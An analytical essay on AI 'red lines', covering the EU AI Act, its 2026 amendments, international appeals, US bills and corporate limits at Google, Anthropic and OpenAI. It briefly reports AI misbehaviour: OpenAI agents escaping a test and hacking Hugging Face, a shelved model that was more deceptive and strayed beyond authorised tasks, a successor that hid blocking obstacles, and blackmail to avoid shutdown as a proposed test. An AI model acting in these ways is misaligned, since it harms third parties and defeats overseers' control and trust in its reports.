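Metzinger wanted binding rules, and the EU adopted some in 2024. The AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition. It allows AI systems that talk like people, but their makers must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The Act does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons.

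### The practices that Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the Act originally listed eight banned practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reproduces the full text, which comes down to this:

| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
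| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| Predicting that a particular person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
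| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; some police uses |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three kinds of search, with prior approval |

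A company that breaks one of the EU AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €700 million, compared with €400 million under the GDPR.

The exceptions for live facial recognition are the most detailed. The police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific threat to life, or to find someone suspected of a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must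 stop and delete everything they have collected.

Most of the limits in the table are consistent with a strict red line, because they only narrow the definition of the banned practice. For example, no benefit excuses a social score that leads to disproportionate treatment. Live facial recognition is different, because those deciding whether the police may use it must consider the harm of not using it. That makes the rule a strict permit system, so it is odd to call it a red line.

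The exception that lets employers use emotion recognition on workers for safety reasons makes sense only if the software can infer emotions, and research on emotions gives good reason to doubt that it can.

Developers can obey most of these bans without any engineering. The ban on manipulation is harder to obey because it covers a system's effects as well as its maker's aims. A chatbot that learned to keep lonely users talking by deceiving them might break the law even if nobody designed it to. In its guidelines on Article 5, the Commission applies the bans to general-purpose systems too, and expects companies not to release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave in a banned way. Article 5 has no exception for developers who can't prevent such behaviour. On paper, then, European law already lets an ethical requirement override technical feasibility when manipulation causes significant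 harm, though proving that a chatbot caused the harm would often be difficult.

### Duties with a feasibility clause

The Act is much more flexible about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies may sell these systems if they manage the risks, make the systems accurate enough and let people oversee them. Article 8 requires companies to meet these duties "taking into account" the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Under the current text of *Article 9*, as given by the European Commission, a developer must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible".

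Suppose a company finds that its recruitment software underrates applicants who took time off work because of illness. It must first redesign the software as far as is technically feasible. If the problem remains, the company must add controls where appropriate, such as having a recruiter read those applications, and it must tell employers about the fault. The remaining risk must still be "acceptable", and this condition has no feasibility exception, so the company may not sell the software if it still treats these applicants unacceptably. Article 9 therefore contains both a feasibility clause and something close to the conditional duty "do not deploy unless the system has the safeguard".

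The condition is weaker in practice than it looks because, for most high-risk systems, the company judges what is acceptable. The company also initially decides whether its system is high-risk. According to *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant rules, a company that thinks its system falls outside the category must document its reasons before selling it. A system for one of the listed uses always counts as high-risk if it profiles people.

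Article 9 also covers only risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design or through adequate technical information. Read literally, it excludes any danger nobody knows how to reduce, so a developer would be better off not knowing how to reduce it. Under Stuart Russell's proposal, by contrast, such a danger would keep the system off the market. A regulator could reply that warning the customer reduces almost any risk a little, so few dangers would fall outside the rule. No court has had to decide this because the duties do not apply yet.

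The other important feasibility clause concerns labelling. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies whose systems generate text, sound, pictures or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a way a computer can detect. This duty is firm, with exceptions such as standard editing, but the marks need to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account "the costs of implementation" and the state of the art.

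A feasibility clause is easy to defend here because a determined person can probably erase any watermark. Including costs is more questionable, because a company could leave out a better watermark that is technically possible but expensive. The clause sets no limit on expense, so regulators will have to decide how much is too much.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus" on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed these duties:

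| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason for the longer delays was that technical standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The missing standards were meant to turn general duties into procedures that a company could follow and an inspector could check. In 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them on subjects including risk management, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The EU delayed the marking duty only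 to give companies time to adapt without disrupting the market.

The EU postponed these safeguards for reasons other than technical impossibility. A recruitment company could have tested its software for unfair results in August 2026 without a European standard, though it might have had to repeat the work once the standard appeared. The EU judged that keeping the original date was not worth the extra cost. Applicants the software rejects will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months, although older laws against discrimination still apply.

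The EU delayed its duties on high-risk AI systems for every company, including those that had done nothing to comply, whereas the US Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed a delay only to carmakers that had made a good-faith effort. The EU also confirmed that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major improvements afterwards.

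*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, also notes that companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and need only take measures to support this. China similarly stopped requiring accurate output from chatbots and instead required measures to improve accuracy.

### A new ban on sexual images of real people

The same amendments added two bans to Article 5, and both took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both carry the maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of turnover. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, on systems that strip clothes from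 photographs of real people, "overwhelmingly women and children".

A general image generator is harder to ban than an app made for this purpose, because the ability to draw a swimmer also lets it draw a real person naked. The EU therefore bans a general system only if making such images is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how it works, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such material on purpose, so generating an image by accident is not a violation.

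This is the first ban in Article 5 to depend on the quality of a company's safeguards, and it blurs the division between absolute bans and duties with feasibility clauses. According to the regulation's introduction, adequate safeguards must both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Suppose the best filters in the industry still let through one request in five. A company using them would match the state of the art, but it could hardly claim that the images were sufficiently unlikely. It would have to keep the system off the market or remove its ability to draw realistic people.

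On that reading, the new ban comes closer to the override view than the labelling rule, because it requires a result as well as an effort. However, the word "reasonable" leaves companies some room to argue. Regulators must also consider how a company distributes its system. This matters for models with published weights, because the developer can't correct copies people have already downloaded.

### Enforcement so far

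The original eight bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to punish violations since that August. The Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. None appears to have done so by early December of that year.

The lack of cases could mean that companies are obeying the bans, or that nobody has looked for violations such as secret emotion recognition in an office. Many authorities were also not ready. Ireland published a bill only in February 2026, and it proposed dividing responsibility for the bans among the central bank, the workplace regulator, the media regulator and the data protection authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that researchers expect such decentralised supervision to lead to uneven enforcement across the EU.

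Older laws cover some of the conduct that Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits. In 2024, for example, the Dutch privacy regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR for building a database of faces from photographs on the internet. The fine shows that a government can punish this practice, but it was not enforcement of Article 5 of the AI Act.

The Commission's AI Office has been more active against the makers of general-purpose models, whom it supervises directly. It gained the power to enforce their duties on 2 August 2026 and sent them its first formal questions three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is small for the job, judging by the size of its evaluation unit as reported in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The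 article also notes that the office's powers began only days after an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models shared by developers. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers crosses one of Russell's red lines but breaks none of the bans in Article 5, which are almost entirely about what people do with AI. The Act deals with dangerous behaviour by the most capable models through a separate duty to assess and reduce serious risks. Under that duty, a company can argue even after something goes wrong that it had done enough to reduce the risk, whereas a red line would make the break-in itself a violation.

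The Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to amend the list, and the 2026 additions show that legislators can act fairly quickly when a harm is obvious and widely condemned.

### International appeals

Scientists have been asking governments for red lines on behaviour since at least March 2024, when Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, three of the world's best-known computer scientists. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) lists the five things they wanted to rule out:

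- An AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- An AI system that takes actions to increase its own power unduly.
- An AI system that substantially helps people to design weapons of mass destruction.
- An AI system that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
- An AI system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

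Three of these lines concern what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. This makes them stricter than a ban on the behaviour and harder to combine with useful products. A model that finds weaknesses in software so that engineers can repair them has much of the skill needed to attack it. The scientists thought that keeping to the lines was possible but would take "a concerted effort" in governance and technical research. DailyAI suspected that AI developers had already crossed some of the lines or soon would.

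No treaty followed, but in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the closest the two governments have come to a shared AI red line, though it was not one of the five Beijing lines and included no inspections or penalties.

More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was published in September 2025 during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them strongly. The call left the choice of lines to governments, which made it easier for people with different worries to sign but postponed the hardest argument. That same week, the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI.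 As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement the campaign wanted.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, repeated the request on 7 September 2026, addressing it to the countries where companies develop AI and the countries that supply those companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). This group is smaller than the full UN membership and includes countries with real influence over chips and data centres. Türk suggested a test that needs no estimate of probability: an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes from its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. A regulator could apply this test after an incident, but that would be too late to prevent the first escape. Türk also intends to approach the companies directly. He asked governments "where is the action?",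 and they have not yet produced an agreement.

Two groups of official advisers to the European Commission took a more gradual approach on 16 November. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. The advisers would let low-risk applications advance faster but require stronger tests, human oversight and effective safeguards for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to withdraw. They asked the EU, which had postponed much of the AI Act four months earlier, to enforce the Act and not to compromise existing laws. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that make them. It is too early to know whether the Commission will follow any of this advice.

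The phrase "absolute prerequisites" suggests that ethical requirements override technical feasibility, but they do so only if the Commission would keep a useful system off the market for failing the tests, rather than give its developer another year while people use it.

### Lines without penalties

Some people who worry about AI would rather nobody drew more red lines until a government was ready to enforce them. They argue that each time developers cross a line without consequences, the public learns to expect the next violation. If terrorists then used AI to carry out a chemical attack, people might see it as one more crossed line rather than a clear reason to act. They want governments to first gain the ability to monitor advanced AI systems and shut them down.

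In a World Economic Forum article, Russell and eight co-authors describe red lines as a starting point for defining what is unacceptable. They hope that the need to comply will lead developers to build better monitoring and automatic shutdown. They also think a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. Clarity helps even before there are penalties, because people can't agree that someone has crossed a line if nobody has defined it. Russell and his co-authors admit that some of their examples don't fully meet these criteria. For instance, what counts as defamation varies between countries, and whether a model has given real help with a weapon depends on what the user already knew.

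The historical evidence partly supports both sides. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but did not provide for inspections, and Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia ten years later. The ban nevertheless survived, and in 1997 a new treaty added inspections. The EU had an enforceable ban on social scoring about six years after a red line against it was deleted. An unenforced red line can therefore become enforceable law, but this took seven decades for chemical weapons, and AI is changing much faster than that. The critics' warning seems more persuasive against new lists from people who have no power to enforce them than against a government that announces a red line while preparing the means to enforce it.

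### Proposals in the US Congress

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a US law could do more than an international declaration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

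The proposals differ in what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator is unsure, it can withhold approval and the model stays off the market.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would therefore not have to meet a fixed standard before release.
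- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to blocking a model that its developer can't show to be safe, because it makes release depend on permission. How strict it would be depends on what evidence the regulator accepts. A regulator that approved every model with good average test results would give little protection against rare disasters. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would probably have to find a reason to intervene, which leaves more of the burden of proof with the public. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could help under either approach, because they would see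 evidence that companies now keep private.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. This is a red line in the strict sense, because proof of safety would not lift the ban. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI systems. If the list of traits is as broad as the magazine believes, that would be a serious fault, because the dangers of superintelligence don't justify banning a homework chatbot.

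Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of all these proposals will probably have to reintroduce them.

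## Do companies keep the red lines they set themselves?

Until Congress passes a law of this kind, American AI companies largely decide for themselves which systems to withhold and which uses to forbid. A company can change its own limits without anyone's permission, so their value depends on whether it keeps them when doing so hurts its business.

### Google's list of forbidden uses

In June 2018 Google published seven principles for its work on AI, along with four kinds of application it would not design or deploy:

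- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so.
- Surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms".
- Technologies meant for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with generally accepted international law.

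Google's own employees had pushed it to make this pledge. The company had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under a programme called Project Maven. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month.

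Only the item on weapons was close to a red line. The item on overall harm let Google weigh benefits against risks, and the item on surveillance relied on internationally accepted norms, which governments disagree about. Even the item on weapons had a gap, because Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software for analysing drone footage is to recognise objects rather than to injure people. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

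Google removed the whole list in February 2025. In a company blog post, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons. It still asks, as it did in 2018, whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks, but in 2018 it also ruled out weapons regardless of the result of that test.

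Neither executive claimed that Google could no longer keep the pledge, and that could hardly have been the reason, since avoiding making weapons requires no engineering. Google said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach over time, so it never promised to keep the list forever. But employees who stayed because of the list had no way to enforce it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was more demanding because keeping it could have meant stopping the company's main work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more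 powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This commitment was close to the view that ethical requirements should override technical feasibility, and it applied to training as well as release.

The promise had some effect. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, at a cost it found reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the 2023 announcement. So a company's promise, like a law, can sometimes force it to develop a missing safeguard, at least when its engineers are fairly close to a solution.

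In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise to pause. The company gave several reasons:

| Reason | Kind |
|---|---|
| Tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold | Technical |
| Nobody yet knows how to protect a model from the most capable state hackers | Technical, though governments could help |
| Governments have been slow to regulate and now put competitiveness first | Political |
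| One company cannot provide the strongest safeguards without the others | Collective |
| If only one developer pauses, less careful ones may move ahead | Competitive |

The problem with thresholds is clearest in biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model can answer test questions well without being able to help an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

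This difficulty doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. The company had already introduced the safeguards in doubtful cases, and it could have continued. It complained that its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

The difficulty of security doesn't explain the change either. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, the lack of a possible safeguard was a reason to pause. It justifies dropping the promise only if pausing is itself a mistake, and Anthropic needs the competitive argument to show that. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the new policy's reasoning that a pause by one developer while others pressed on "could result in a world that is less safe". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer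 bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The technical reasons are genuine, but the case for dropping the promise depends mainly on the competitive one.

Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the safeguards for its most capable models loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Instead, version 3.0 separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports. METR's critical review in October suggests that this kind of scrutiny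 can be useful, but it cannot stop a model as the old promise could have.

Critics reply that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping is against the company's interests. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. One critic answered that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was doing so, and had invited him to hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every such promise by an AI company worthless.

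That last conclusion goes too far, since the policy did produce safeguards in 2025. Anthropic also made the change openly, before it reached the levels it expected to be unmanageable. But a company can avoid ever breaking a rule by changing it before it applies. Anthropic kept its promise while it could manage the safeguards and gave it up when it expected that it couldn't. This is weak evidence that a voluntary promise will hold in the cases where people need it most.

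### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei met US defense secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss two other limits. Anthropic kept both limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic already let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, and it agreed to drop most of its restrictions. But it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare,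 in which an AI system attacks people without a human deciding on each attack.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of the two limits. For autonomous warfare, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Developers often cite what AI cannot do as a reason to relax a safeguard, such as a requirement to be accurate about people. Anthropic instead cited it as a reason not to use the system, which is what the override view recommends. If tests showed that a later model made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse.

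Anthropic's main objection to surveillance was that it would work, so the objection would get stronger as models improved. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. A government might, for example, lawfully buy records of people's movements, purchases and contacts, but without AI it would need an enormous staff to turn them into a profile of every citizen. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information than its users intended.

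Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". At the meeting he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have "any veto power" over the department. There is a good argument for his position, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they depend on it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

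But a company that declines to sell its product for some purpose doesn't control the army if the army can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The limits were also only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

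The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He then formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company challenged each in a different court:

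| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three appeals judges) |
| Law behind the label | A procurement law that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No |
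| Result | Blocks this label, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government at first argued that Anthropic could secretly alter or switch off Claude during an operation, but later largely abandoned this claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but did not accept that it may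 try to ruin one it has rejected.

The majority in Washington saw the dispute as one over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. They found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). He also thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" in future (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

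Katsas's fear has some basis, because a developer can train a new model to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon's tests before installation might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations. But the same risk exists with every supplier of large language models, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had said openly what it would not allow. If openness about a limit makes a company look less trustworthy, other companies have a reason to keep their limits vague or to have none.

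Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

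Anthropic has so far kept both limits at considerable risk to its business. It told the San Francisco court that the full sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government answered that the company's valuation had risen, but Lin pointed out that her temporary order had held back the sanctions since March. A smaller company without the money for two lawsuits might well have given in.

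The company's conduct that week was neither clearly principled nor clearly unprincipled. It gave up a promise that would have restrained its own research but kept two limits that restrained a customer. Keeping the limits may have cost it a great deal of money, but a long pause could have made it fall behind the leading developers.

### Products that companies withheld

Companies sometimes hold back a product that fails their own standards instead of lowering the standards. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

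The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that it scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. So the standard OpenAI enforced may have been closer to "no worse than the model people already use" than to a fixed level of safety. That rule is still useful because it stops standards from slipping as models become more capable, but it does not establish that the existing model was safe enough.

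In October 2025 Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced that it would withdraw open-ended chat, an already popular product, from users under 18 by 25 November. It limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. Parents had sued the company after the deaths of children who used the service. The company said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers, even when content filters work perfectly.

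Character.AI had already tried safeguards, including a separate model for teenagers. But a better filter would not solve the problem if the conversations themselves might be harmful, so the company restricted who could use the product. It did this only after deaths, lawsuits and political pressure. Lawyers and regulators pushed Character.AI to adopt a limit, unlike Google, which had dropped one under competitive pressure.

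Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. There is no good evidence that protecting teenagers caused it. The company had said that minors were a small share of its users, and it also faced lawsuits over what had happened before it introduced those protections.

### Does restraint hand the field to others?

The usual argument against restraint by a single company is that a competitor will do what it refuses to do. The Pentagon dispute gives this argument some support. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in that agreement as "safety theater". If Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon from using AI in ways the company thought dangerous, its refusal may have achieved little.

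A company can have a reason not to do something harmful itself, whatever others do. Someone who refuses to sell a gun to an angry man has acted rightly even if the shop next door sells him one. This reason is strongest when the company's own product would injure a particular person. If a company's chatbot falsely calls a man a murderer, the company can't defend itself by saying that a rival's chatbot might have done the same. If both chatbots do it, he is worse off than if only one had.

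The competition objection is more serious for catastrophic risks, because the total danger from all developers is what matters. Suppose a careful developer creates a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and two rivals create a 3% risk each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6%. If its customers and investors move to the rivals, and the extra money leads each rival to rush and raises its risk to 4%, the total rises to about 8%. In this example, stopping alone increases the total risk only if it raises each rival's risk by more than half a percentage point.

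Nobody can measure these risks, but the example shows that the objection succeeds only if the pause makes careless rivals noticeably more dangerous. This is plausible if a company abandons advanced AI for years, but much less so if it delays one model by a few weeks. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its next model roughly tied with Anthropic's best on a broad index of capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026).

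A careful company that stays in the AI race also intensifies the race. Its new models push its competitors to respond, and investors who see its revenue put more money into the whole industry. A company that defends its participation by pointing to careless rivals should count this effect too.

### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 several leading companies said they wanted everyone to slow down. Amodei argued in an essay that developers should leave more time between major advances to test each new model properly. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Amodei cited the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Musk agreed within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

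These statements show that the heads of rival companies think AI development is moving too fast, so they can't easily argue that good engineering requires the present pace. But companies can make such statements without changing what they do, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes strong incentives not to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that only better and better models could justify, and Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve models. Any of them could do that without waiting for the others. Trump repeated that he would not slow AI down.

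Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, declined to join the effort. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited liability and competition. If his point about liability is that companies already have to pay for the harm they cause, it is fair for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. His refusal also makes the competition objection more concrete, because the other companies can now name a large rival that has not agreed to slow down. Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal either, although Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, defended it as responsible.

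### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in San Francisco, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to restrain improvements to their products (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Subscribers pay for models that keep getting better, so a secret agreement to hold improvements back would harm them much as an agreement to raise prices would.

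American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition, but it doesn't stop a company from deciding on its own to delay a product. OpenAI could therefore shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without antitrust risk, but it could face that risk if it had first promised Anthropic to do so in return for a similar delay. The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement. Several people expressing the same opinion is not usually enough.

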